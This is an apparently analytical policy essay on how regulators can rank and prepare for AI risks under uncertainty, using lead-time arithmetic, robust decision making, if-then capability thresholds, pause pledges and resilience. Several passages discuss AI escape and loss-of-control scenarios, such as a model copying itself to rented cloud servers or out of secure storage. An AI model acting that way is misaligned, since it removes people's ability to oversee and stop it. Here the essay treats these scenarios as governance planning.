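If the regulator knows almost nothing about the dates, it might treat each scenario as equally likely to arrive in any month of the next ten years. Each then has a 10% chance of arriving between months 30 and 42, and the gains are 2 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. This ranks the scenarios in the same order as expected harm does. The formula improves on expected harm only if the regulator can distinguish between the scenarios' arrival dates or action times.

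The ranking also depends on the assumption that harm occurs on the arrival date, when often that date only begins a period of exposure. If any harm from A is equally likely to occur in each month of the four years after arrival, a measure ready in month 30 would cover 30 of those 48 months, and one ready in month 42 would cover 18. The gain for A becomes 20 × 12/48, or 5. On the same assumption, B's gain falls to 1.25, because even a late measure would be in place for much of the exposure period, so A now ranks first.

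The dosing scenario works in the same way. The home services open in month 24 and a rule takes 30 months to prepare, so the rule will be late whether the regulator starts now or in a year, and the all-or-nothing formula gives a gain of zero. But the services will run without a rule for six months if the regulator starts now, and for 18 months if it starts in a year. At a 4% yearly chance of a mass overdose, starting now lowers the likelihood of one by about 3.9 percentage points, or about 196 fewer expected hospital admissions, so a regulator may have good reason to start even when it can't finish in time.

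These results suggest that the regulator should next find out whether C could arrive within three and a half years, because that would do more to settle the ranking than a better estimate of B's likelihood.

### Urgency in published schemes

The formula measures the urgency of a piece of work, whereas published schemes more often rate the urgency of a risk. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses two criteria, urgency and consequences, to define four situations, each with its own response. Consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

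| Urgency | Consequences | Response |
|---|---|---|
| High | Local | Act quickly to contain the harm |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Test before deployment, and keep the means to intervene afterwards |
| Lower | Widespread, building up gradually | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |
| Lower | Local and easy to correct | Manage routinely and review from time to time |

The scheme sets no numerical thresholds, so it is easy to use but hard to check. It would probably place A in the second row, where the responses include restricting use and postponing deployment. The formula also favours quick measures for A, and postponement could give slower ones time to take effect. If the regulator could delay deployment by 18 months, A would arrive in month 30, just as a 30-month measure begun now came into force, and the gain from starting that measure would rise from zero to 20.

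Two officials could disagree about B. One might plan for month 24 and ask for tests before deployment, while the other plans for month 48 and recommends monitoring. The scheme doesn't account for how long the response takes, so they can't use it to settle the disagreement. It would put C under monitoring, which is sensible if the measure takes 30 months but a serious mistake if it takes 79.

The World Internet Conference wants assessors to sort the risks again as capabilities spread. It lists a cluster of similar incidents and a big expansion in use as reasons to reconsider a risk that is under routine management. Sorting the risks again matters more than where they are first placed, since most early placements will rest on poor evidence.

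The UK's fourth climate risk assessment uses a more developed system. In *Chapter 1*, Jaroszweski, Dawson and colleagues describe how experts score 43 risks and opportunities for magnitude and for confidence in the evidence, in four periods from the present day to the 2080s. A matrix turns the scores into one of six levels of urgency. A very large risk with good evidence gets "critical action needed" if it falls in the 2050s or earlier, but only "more action needed" if it falls in the 2080s.

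A large risk with weak evidence gets a new label, "critical investigation", if it is expected by the 2050s, and governments should then prioritise filling the gaps in the evidence. Scenario X, which has a likelihood between 0.01% and 1% and would cause a million deaths, would fit here. If its 100 to 10,000 expected deaths were a yearly figure, its magnitude would be high or very high, and poor evidence would lead to investigation instead of a lower ranking. Governments may still need to act while they investigate. Of the 16 risks that received the label, 12 also needed more action in the present day or the 2030s, where assessors were surer of the size of the harm.

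The matrix also has no entry for action time, although the previous British assessment considered it. UK Climate Risk's *Technical report (CCRA3-IA)* gave priority to early work on decisions with long lead times, and to decisions, such as those on major infrastructure, that commit a country to one course for decades. An AI regulator using either scheme could also ask how long the response would take.

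Climate assessors also separate the size of a harm from its date. They estimate what happens at a given level of global warming, such as 2 °C, and work out separately when the world will reach it. Jaroszweski and colleagues admit that this suits some harms badly, including sea level rise, which depends on the speed and duration of warming. An AI assessor could estimate the harm at a given capability level and leave the date to a separate forecast. This approach would have the same weakness, because a society with five years to adapt to a capability will suffer less than one with five months.

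### Collingridge's dilemma

Some people think regulators should not try to act this early at all. The best-known form of this argument comes from a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. He argued that while a technology is still easy to change, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and that by the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

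The evidence dilemma is about the quality of the evidence, and Collingridge adds that the power to act declines as the evidence improves. In the formula, waiting a year makes the estimates of likelihood and severity more precise but lowers the chance that regulators will be ready.

Genus and Stirling disagree with critics of early action who argue that regulators know too little at the start. They reply that people can avoid big mistakes by drawing on what they know about similar decisions, even if they lack working knowledge of the technology. For example, a health regulator knows how patients with weak kidneys react to an overdose before any AI dosing service exists. This argument is much weaker for scenarios such as loss of control over AI, which have no close parallels.

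How hard it is to control a technology late depends on how people build and spread it. Collingridge described several ways to make late control easier, including keeping a range of technical options available so that nobody relies on one, and building systems that tolerate error. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite his dilemma without discussing these remedies. For AI, control becomes hard once hospitals have dismissed the staff who used to do the work, and nearly impossible once people have downloaded the model. The dilemma is therefore most serious for the release of open-weight models and for services that replace human skills.

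### What waiting is worth

Economists have a precise argument for delaying decisions that can't be undone. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of land permanently or preserve it and keep the choice open until people know more about its value. They showed that this flexibility has a value of its own, called option value, even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk.

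Opponents of early regulation can apply the same reasoning to rules, which are hard to repeal. The strength of their argument depends on the numbers. Suppose a year of research would show for certain whether B will happen, and the measure against it would take staff time and forgo benefits worth 5 units in total. The regulator has three plans.

| Plan | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost | Net benefit |
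|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the whole measure now | 6.7 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Wait a year, then begin only if B is real | 3.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Begin now, and stop after a year if B is not real | 6.7 | 0.95 | 5.7 |

Waiting is better than committing now. It gives up 3.3 units of protection, but it has a 90% chance of saving the measure's cost of 5 units, for an expected saving of 4.5 units. Committing now would be better if the measure cost less than about 3.7 units.

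The third plan beats the other two, assuming that the first year of study and drafting costs 0.5 units and that the regulator spends the remaining 4.5 only if it continues. The regulator keeps its place in the queue without committing to the rule. This removes much of the conflict between acting and waiting, provided that the early stages are cheap and officials are willing to abandon work they have begun. Neither condition is certain in a ministry that has announced a bill.

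The case for waiting also depends on the regulator learning something in the meantime. If the regulator learned nothing from the year of research, a measure begun late would still cost 5 units but prevent only 3.3, a net loss of 1.7. People who recommend waiting for better evidence should therefore be able to name the study they are waiting for and the month its results are due. For B, results after month 18 are useless, because a 30-month measure begun then would not be finished by even the latest arrival date.

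### Harm that nobody can undo

Supporters of precaution can use the same economics, because an AI release may be as permanent as a building on wild land. Suppose an open-weight model would bring 15 units of benefit but has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of 15 − 10, or 5, so release looks worthwhile. If the developer waits a year for tests that would reveal any danger, it loses 3 units of benefit but can release the model only if it is safe. Waiting then has an expected value of 90% × 12, or 10.8, more than twice that of releasing now.

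Option value is a reason to prefer steps that can be reversed, so much of the dispute is about whether the rule or the harm is harder to reverse. The quick amendment of the AI Act suggests that some rules are fairly easy to change, whereas the release of a downloadable model is hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, that regulatory regimes tend to be harder to change than people expect. They may be right about whole regimes, since the amendment left the structure of the act unchanged.

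The precautionary principle goes further than option value, and it has several versions. The strictest requires anyone who wants to do something that might be dangerous to prove first that it is safe. Winter and Bullock call this bad policy because regulation can do more harm than the risk it addresses. They are more comfortable with the EU's version, which weighs the downsides of acting against those of not acting.

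Another version treats extinction as an infinite harm, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that it settles what governments should do. Restrictions in democracies might leave the research to authoritarian states, and powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the stakes could be infinite on both sides. They rely instead on the observation that new technologies have usually brought a net benefit in the long run. That record is weak evidence here because it includes only technologies that humanity survived.

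Infinite severity also breaks the ranking. Every scenario given infinite severity would have an infinite gain if it had any chance of arriving between months 30 and 42, so a one in a billion danger would tie with a one in ten danger. A regulator that takes extinction seriously still has to give it a very large finite severity or handle it outside the ranking. The World Internet Conference comes close to handling it outside the ranking. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the best humans across important fields, and asks for caution in both research and deployment on the path to it because nobody can yet guarantee that people would stay in control.

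### False alarms and premature rules

A rule made early can regulate the wrong thing. Winter and Bullock cite America's Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which was meant to address home taping but became mostly obsolete almost at once when personal computers spread. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has held up better.

Winter and Bullock's example from AI is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its R1 system. The smaller figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the comparison is a little unfair. Winter and Bullock also report that an earlier draft of the bill had a definition that was easier to update. The bill is therefore better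 evidence against fixing a number in a statute than against legislating early.

False alarms can also lead to deaths. Winter and Bullock describe the libertarian argument that excessive regulation of nuclear power kept people burning dirtier fuels, causing hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. They point out that the argument does not extend to nuclear weapons, which no sensible person would leave to the market. A regulator worried about both false alarms and missed threats has to judge whether an AI system is more like nuclear power or nuclear weapons, and a general-purpose model may resemble both.

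Counting false alarms is a poor way to judge early warnings, because the cost of responding to each alarm matters as much as how often alarms turn out false. If the health regulator prepared for ten scenarios like B, each with a true likelihood of 10%, about nine would never happen. At 5 units each, the measures would cost 50 in total and prevent about 67 units of harm, so the programme would be worthwhile even though critics could call nine-tenths of it needless. At 7 units each, the measures would cost 70, more than the harm they prevented.

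Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) note in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* that if developers foresee a harm and prevent it, the forecast will look like a false alarm. They would judge an assessment by its process, such as how people looked for harms and whether they acted on what they found.

This reply is correct but easy to abuse, because anyone whose warning doesn't come true can claim to have averted the danger. A thorough process doesn't rule out such abuse. A better check is to compare places or companies that heeded the warning with similar ones that ignored it. If both did equally well, the warning was probably unnecessary.

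Waiting can also lead to bad rules. Winter and Bullock oppose heavy regulation of developers now, but they warn that a government caught unprepared by a sudden danger may regulate too harshly or incompetently. They want the government to begin its own preparations at once, noting that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years.

### Worst cases and present harm

Another complaint is that anticipation serves the wrong people. Seth Lazar's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) presents this and related objections, then answers them. Forecasts of enormous AI power may help the companies that sell it, and a focus on imagined disasters may draw attention away from people whom AI harms today. Also, if assessors study only the worst outcomes, they have nothing to offer in the more likely futures where AI changes society without destroying it.

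Present harm is large enough to compete with emerging risks for regulators' staff. The World Internet Conference cites a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The monitor counted about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in media reports in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The conference warns that press coverage and changes in data collection affect the totals, so the true rate of harm may have grown faster or slower than the counts.

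Lazar denies that attention is a fixed quantity. He argues that whether campaigning on one danger weakens campaigning on another is a factual question that nobody can settle without evidence. He adds that future harms could be more serious than current ones, and that refusing to look at them would be irrational. This is a better defence of researchers and campaigners than of regulators, because an inspector who spends five months on scenario B cannot spend those months on fraud.

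Regulators can use the formula to compare the two if they count the partial value of a late measure. Suppose AI voice fraud does 8 units of harm every year, and a measure that takes six months would halve it. Starting now instead of in a year gives 12 more months of protection, which prevents 4 units of harm. That is more than the 3.3 units for B, so the fraud ranks first. If the measure would cut fraud by only a quarter, the gain would be 2 units and B would rank first. This ranking does not automatically favor distant disasters, but it may still leave out slow harms that are hard to put in units, such as the loss of skills or trust.

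Lazar takes the record of bad predictions more seriously. He mentions early fears that AI-generated content would by itself destroy democratic institutions, and fears that online recommendations would inevitably trap people in bubbles of like-minded opinion. He thinks forecasters made these mistakes because they reasoned from what a technology could do and ignored how people and institutions would respond. He contrasts these predictions with research on discriminatory algorithms, where warnings led to better design and less harm than the early literature might have suggested.

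Lazar's remedy is to stay within what he calls the technological horizon, the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from present AI systems and institutions. Within it, assessors should ask which features of a plausible system would make particular harms more likely, and should avoid predicting how everything will turn out. A scenario with a stated likelihood already does some of this, because it allows that the harm may not happen. Lazar would extend the method to AI that transforms every part of society, because he thinks such AI will probably resemble today's systems and be built by today's leading companies. He admits that reasonable experts disagree.

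Lazar thinks anticipation is most worthwhile when four conditions hold: technical progress is fast, little time passes between discovery and wide use, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people can influence those outcomes. He considers the second condition the contentious one. In his account, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that it often takes a long time to turn new technology into working products, which would let regulators wait longer before acting. Lazar answers that AI companies can reach billions of people with a software update.

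The two views lead to different lists. If adoption takes a decade, many scenarios that look like B are closer to C, and the regulator can learn more before it starts. If adoption takes weeks, those scenarios are closer to A, and a 30-month rule is the wrong tool. Adoption time probably differs from one use to another, since a chatbot feature can reach everyone overnight while a hospital has to buy equipment and train staff. For each scenario, a regulator could look up how long similar products took to reach most of their users and use that figure to estimate the arrival date.

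## Preparing without a reliable forecast

For some scenarios, a regulator will find no similar product from which to estimate an arrival date and no likelihood estimate that its experts accept. It still has to act, and one option is to compare measures instead of scenarios, by estimating how much harm would remain under each measure if each scenario came true.

### Choosing a measure that holds up in several futures

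Robust decision making is a method for making this comparison under deep uncertainty. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, explains that analysts use computers to test strategies against a very large number of plausible futures, without trying to predict which will happen. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a four-step cycle. Decision-makers and analysts decide on the goals and the available measures, calculate how each measure would perform in each future, look for groups of futures in which a measure fails, and weigh the measures against one another. If they find a weakness they can fix, they redesign the measure and start again.

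Suppose the health regulator can afford only one of two measures. It could require developers to test every update on simulated patients with weak kidneys, or it could require clinics to keep staff who can spot an overdose and set doses by hand. The regulator worries about the faulty update, a criminal tampering with the running model, and a breakdown that leaves patients without doses. The table gives invented figures for the units of harm that would remain under each measure.

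| Measure | Faulty update | Tampering | Breakdown | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney test for every update (narrow) | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Trained staff in clinics (general) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

If exactly one of the three scenarios happens, and the faulty update has probability p, the kidney test leaves an expected loss of 10p + 100(1 − p). That is lower than the staff's expected loss of 50 only if p is above 5/9, or about 56%. The experts therefore only have to agree on whether p is above that threshold. If the engineers say 20% and the doctors say 50%, both should choose the staff. If the doctors instead say 70%, the two groups would choose differently, and the regulator's next study should find out whether p is above 56%.

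A measure's regret in a given scenario is the harm it leaves minus the least harm any available measure would have left. (*Lecture 04* (2025), a set of course slides, gives an equivalent formula in terms of benefits, adapted from Lempert and Collins.) If a regulator chose the staff and then faced a faulty update, 50 units of harm would remain. The test would have left 10, so the regret would be 40. If it chose the test and then faced tampering, the regret would be 50. A regulator that wants the smallest maximum regret chooses the staff.

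This rule uses no probabilities, which can be a serious fault. If the faulty update had a 95% probability, the expected loss would be 14.5 with the test and 50 with the staff, but the regret rule would still choose the staff. The rule makes sense only when nobody can defend a figure like 95%.

Regret also depends on which measures are being compared. Suppose somebody proposes a stricter test that prevents all the harm from a faulty update but none from the other two scenarios. The staff's maximum regret then rises from 40 to 50, the same as the kidney test's, although neither measure has changed.

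A third approach is to count the scenarios in which the harm stays below a tolerable limit. If the limit is 60 units, the staff option passes in all three scenarios and the test option in one. If it is 40, the test option still passes in one and the staff option in none. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) works out conditions under which such rules agree or disagree, using cases from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands. It also describes a common finding that different rules can rank the same options differently. A regulator who calls a measure "robust" should therefore name the rule used to judge it.

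The redesign step is often the most useful part of the method. The kidney test fails whenever the harm doesn't come from an update, so the regulator might pair a simpler test with a smaller reserve of staff, a plan that simply ranking the three scenarios would not have suggested. The losses would then be 30, 60 and 60. The maximum regret falls to 20, and the plan has the lowest expected loss whenever the faulty update's probability is between one third and two thirds.

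### Rating what governments can do

Planners in American defence, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection already use methods of this kind, and Mengesha and colleagues want governments to use them for AI crises. They take the scenarios from their grid, then list 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing an AI system already in use.

Consider a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud servers, and the capability of cutting off its computing power. The rater asks three yes-or-no questions:

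- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

The rater then scores its effectiveness and its side effects on the public from 1 to 3, writing down the reasons before choosing each score. A government would probably fail the second question here, because it would need legal powers over cloud companies, and contacts there, before the model escaped.

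The timing of the response affects the score, so the raters divide each scenario into moments. They assess a capability at the first moment when it is needed, a well-meaning government would know and agree that it should act, and the action could still reach its target.

Five decision rules turn the ratings into priorities. Each rule scores a capability by the share of scenarios in which that capability meets the rule's conditions.

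| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | It is load-bearing and the scenario threatens humanity's existence |

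Most rules gave a similar order, and almost all put mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios and containing deployed AI systems came first with 32%. Mengesha and colleagues argue that if a fuller study confirms the general agreement, a government could start on the shared priorities before deciding how much risk it is willing to take.

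The idea is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. The full grid has 1,820 cells (65 capabilities by 28 scenarios), with up to five judgements in each. The team ran out of time after 13 capabilities, each rated at most twice. The raters were co-authors of the paper, not an outside panel.

Some of the agreement also comes from how the rules are defined. A capability that meets the decisive-only or do-no-harm conditions in a scenario always meets the no-regret conditions there, and one that counts under the worst-case rule always counts as load-bearing. All five rules use the same effectiveness scores, so a rater who overestimates coordination favors it under every rule. A better test would have a separate panel of raters apply each rule.

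A scoring convention may further favour coordination, because raters assess each capability as if the capabilities needed to act on its output were already in place. An emergency committee can therefore score well even though, in a real crisis, it might meet within the hour and find that no official has the power to shut anything down.

The convention matters most for loss of control, where some scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. A government with an independent 90% chance of getting each of the 12 right would get them all right only about 28% of the time. Funding only the top three items on the list might therefore achieve almost nothing in these scenarios. Partial preparation is worth more for biological scenarios, which needed far fewer indispensable capabilities.

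The team also measured the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise. It was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological harm and 36% for cyber attacks. The last two gaps are probably smaller mainly because health services and cyber security agencies already exist. The cheapest remedies Mengesha and colleagues propose are naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking in advance which contacts in companies and allied governments would answer a call.

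### Whether the library decides the answer

Leaving the scenarios unweighted avoids the need for likelihood estimates, but Mengesha and colleagues concede that it makes the composition of the library "the implicit weighting". Critics can even argue that whoever builds the library has decided the answer.

The dosing example shows that splitting one scenario into several can reverse a ranking even when the underlying risks stay the same. With the three scenarios weighted equally, the kidney test leaves an average loss of 70 and the staff leave 50. Now suppose a careful official splits the faulty update into three scenarios, one each for kidney patients, children and people on several medicines, and the kidney test happens to work in all three. The library now has five scenarios, and the test's average loss falls to (3 × 10 + 100 + 100) ÷ 5 = 46, which is better than the staff's.

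Splitting scenarios this way can change an average, but it doesn't change maximum regret, which depends only on the worst row. However, a single extreme scenario can decide the choice under maximum regret. If the official adds a slow overdose that the test would cut to 10 units but that staff would notice late and leave at 70, the staff's maximum regret rises to 60 and the rule favors the test.

Researchers have found the same problem outside AI. Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource developments to climate change scenarios*, compared plans optimised for robustness under different groups of climate scenarios and found important differences between the plans. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of scenario selection on robustness*, developed a method for measuring how the choice of scenarios affects robustness, because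 earlier evidence of this effect was anecdotal.

The objection's arithmetic is correct, but the answer isn't necessarily arbitrary. A team can report how much the weights would have to change to alter the order. In the original dosing table, the faulty update's weight would have to rise from a third to 56%. If a critic had to put 95% of the weight on one threat class to change a government's first priority, the size of that class in the library would hardly matter. Mengesha and colleagues partly do this by recalculating their results within each class, so a reader who worries only about biology can ignore the rest.

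### Replacing dates with thresholds

Mengesha and colleagues admit that their method does not determine when a government should pay for a capability it may never need. If-then commitments address that question by having a company or government promise to take a specific measure once a model crosses a specific capability threshold. For example, if a model can complete eight-hour hacking tasks half the time, the developer must protect the model's weights against theft by a foreign state.

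The promise works whether the model arrives in 2027 or 2035, so nobody needs to forecast the date. It also lets the two sides argue about costs while the measure is still hypothetical. They only have to agree on what would be dangerous, which is easier than agreeing on when it will happen, but still hard. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, where uncertainty about where a threshold lies has blocked joint action.

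The trigger has to be set below the dangerous level, because the promised safeguards take time to install. Suppose installation takes six months and the developer tests its models every three months. A model could cross the trigger just after a test, so up to nine months could pass before the safeguards are ready. With the doubling times that the UK AI Security Institute estimated for hacking tasks, the trigger would have to be set as follows.

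| Doubling time | Growth in nine months | Trigger for a danger level of eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.2 times | About 3 hours 40 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 3.8 times | About 2 hours 10 minutes |

If the developer chose the higher trigger and progress followed the faster rate, the model could reach eight-hour tasks in a little over five months, and the safeguards would be almost four months late. If tests can miss an ability, as in the detection model of Bova and colleagues, the margin would need to be even wider. A threshold therefore removes the need to forecast a date, but whoever sets the margin still has to forecast how fast models will improve.

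The developer can also pause work at the threshold until the safeguards are ready. The danger then stops growing in the meantime, so a much smaller margin is enough. A pause doesn't remove all the risk, since a model that already exists can do harm during testing, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. But a company that gives up the option of pausing needs a wider margin to be equally safe.

### What happened to the pause pledge

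Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026 in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the new policy makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by rivals.

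The case for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little. If a rival one month behind keeps working, the dangerous capability arrives a month later at a less cautious company. A firm with shareholders will also find it hard to bear the cost of pausing alone, as Mengesha and colleagues accept.

The argument against a condition about competitors is that a promise made in advance is supposed to hold even when keeping it becomes a disadvantage. The condition also changes what the threshold measures. Under the old pledge, someone who knew the model's abilities and safeguards could predict whether Anthropic would pause. Now predicting a pause also requires knowing how far ahead the company is and what its rivals are doing. If several developers are roughly level and all adopt the same condition, none has a significant lead, so none pauses.

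Conditional promises could still work if the companies could check on one another, because each would pause on seeing that the others had paused. Without a way to check, the promises never take effect, however sincere the companies are. Mengesha and colleagues found in 2026 that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. OpenAI decided for itself when its models reached High and then Critical in cybersecurity.

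One company's revision doesn't prove that voluntary commitments fail, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept its old pledge when the time came. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) cites the judgement of the *International AI Safety Report* that evidence on how well company frameworks work in practice remains limited, and that the frameworks vary in scope, thresholds and enforceability.

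Governments can write if-then rules of their own. Xavier proposes that public bodies set triggers in advance for the AI they use, so that new capabilities, a pattern of incidents or signs of misuse would automatically lead to tighter access, independent review or suspension. Each body would review its triggers every three or six months. Nobody has tested this framework, but a ministry can check its own incident records and switch off its own system without relying on a developer for either.

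For triggers inside a developer, Winter and Bullock suggest adding outside auditors once companies have to report to the government. The auditors would check whether a company's safety policy is adequate and whether the company follows it, and some leading developers have asked for such a requirement. Employees could also expose a missed threshold. California's frontier AI law protects staff who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address those risks, so an engineer on another team who saw the test results would not be protected.

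Someone must also be able to act on the reports. California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues argue that such laws rely on an agency being able to trace, contain and repair what a company reports. They judged that a government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities they examined.

### Resilience

Thresholds, audits and pauses act on the AI developer, while resilience measures act on everyone else. The *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* (2026), written by three researchers with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, proposes that governments strengthen society against harms whose probability they can't predict. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* lists the guide's three aims, which are to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads, and preserve the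 capacity to adapt as knowledge improves.

A health regulator could apply all three to the dosing service. It could require a human check for patients with weak kidneys, which reduces vulnerability. It could make developers send each update to 1% of patients first, which limits the spread. An update that would have put 5,000 patients in hospital would then put about 50 there, provided doctors spotted the pattern at this stage. The regulator could also make clinics keep staff who can set doses by hand, which preserves the capacity to change course. It can see that these steps help without estimating how often updates fail.

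Staged release is the cheapest of the three, and it works even against faults that nobody has thought of. It works less well against harms that take months to appear. If the overdoses caused slow kidney damage, the update could go from 1% of patients to all of them before any doctor noticed the harm.

RAND (2026) argues in *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* that the central goal of AI policy should be the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Its main reason is that experts disagree strongly about the speed and risks of AI, and resilience is useful across that range of views. Meanwhile, exposure to AI is growing. The share of firms in OECD countries that use AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

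*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that preparation can also be a competitive advantage, because a country that handles recurring AI accidents well could overtake one that built the best models first. It draws on Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are a normal feature of complex technological systems. The full RAND paper argues that resilience matters more as AI risks become more severe, more systemic and more likely to spread.

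That holds as long as people are able to recover. Resilience lowers the harm that follows an event, so it helps most against harms made up of many small incidents, such as fraud, hacking and faulty services, where people can learn from the first cases. In an engineered pandemic, vaccines, protective equipment and spare hospital beds can save a great many lives, but not those of people who die before these are available. Resilience cannot help after a permanent loss of human control, because adapting and recovering require that people still make the decisions.

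Supporters of resilience tend to play down its cost. Clinics that keep trained staff in reserve give up part of the saving that made the AI service attractive. A competitor without a reserve will look more efficient in every year without an accident, so clinics may need a legal duty or a subsidy to keep theirs.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare now and regulate heavily only if they must, a strategy they call radical optionality. It rests on four assumptions: that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that its military uses will force governments to oversee it, and that the capacity to do so takes years to build. The strategy requires only a real possibility that such AI will arrive, so governments can follow it without predicting a date.

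The measures mostly give governments information and people. Companies would report test results and security measures, and government institutes would test models. Agencies would hire more experts than they currently need, perhaps with a reserve of private specialists to call on in an emergency. Laws would let an agency update the definition of a frontier model, and Congress would not override state AI laws before it had a replacement. Winter and Bullock estimate that an earlier American reporting proposal would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

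The "radical" part is the budget. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit, and say the money would be well spent even if there were a 95% chance of wasting it. For a $1 billion programme with a 5% chance of success to be worthwhile, success has to be worth more than $20 billion, which is plausible if the alternative is a mishandled industrial revolution. But AI experts are scarce too. Winter and Bullock themselves report that the American and European governments struggle to hire them, partly because companies can pay many times as much. Even with an unlimited budget, governments would have to hire these experts away from other work, and some of them now work on safety inside the companies.

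The strategy's benefit depends on how much it shortens the action time. The dosing rule, for example, has an action time of 30 months. If the regulator already had the test results and the inspectors, the assessment might take two months instead of five, and standards and staffing two instead of seven. That would cut the action time to 22 months, which is within the 24-month lead time, so preparation alone would put the rule in place on time. If the regulator also had the legal powers, it would need only nine months.

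At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete grows about 25 times in 22 months. For this risk, legal powers matter more than staff. Winter and Bullock favour flexible rules, including if-then rules. They accept that the classic catastrophes call for fast executive action, but they deliberately leave out a large expansion of emergency powers because they fear that a government would turn such powers on its opponents. They cite a dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War misused wartime authorities to punish Anthropic over a contract.

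Wasil and colleagues want the government to be able to halt dangerous AI research within 48 hours, so they would have to accept the danger that it misuses this power. Winter and Bullock have to accept the danger that a well-informed government can't act in time. Neither side has a way to compare the two dangers. A narrow power that lapses unless a legislature renews it might satisfy some people on both sides, though a government could still misuse it before it lapses.

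### Harms that neither approach can reverse

Resilience and radical optionality cover different parts of the problem. The table sets them against five harms.

| Harm | What resilience can do | What radical optionality can do | What stays irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update to a service on the developer's servers | Staff notice early and take over | Inspectors already have the test results | Injuries before the alarm |
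| Hacking with a downloadable model | Firms repair weaknesses and keep backups | Government testers warn firms before release | The copies in circulation |
| An engineered pandemic | Vaccines, protective equipment, spare hospital beds | Tests and secure weights before release | The deaths, and perhaps the disease |
| Theft of a model's weights | Little until somebody uses them | Security standards and intelligence, in advance | The thief's copy |
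| Permanent loss of human control | Little | Earlier warning and more time to stop | The loss itself |

In the first row, a regulator can wait and see, because the developer can withdraw the update and restore normal service for everyone not already harmed. The theft of weights is different. Winter and Bullock point out that a company with secure weights can delay a dangerous model's release until protections are ready, but a foreign power that already has the weights can use them as it likes. Security work is therefore useful only if engineers finish it before anyone tries to steal the weights.

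Loss of control is the hardest case for a strategy that waits for clear evidence, because the first clear evidence might be the event itself. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may at some point stop being enough, and that a direct regulatory response could then be necessary. They don't give a test for recognising that point, but an if-then rule could provide one, such as a required halt when testing first shows that a model can copy itself out of secure storage and keep running. The rule would need a safety margin, an outside tester and an official with the power to enforce it, all in place before such a model existed.
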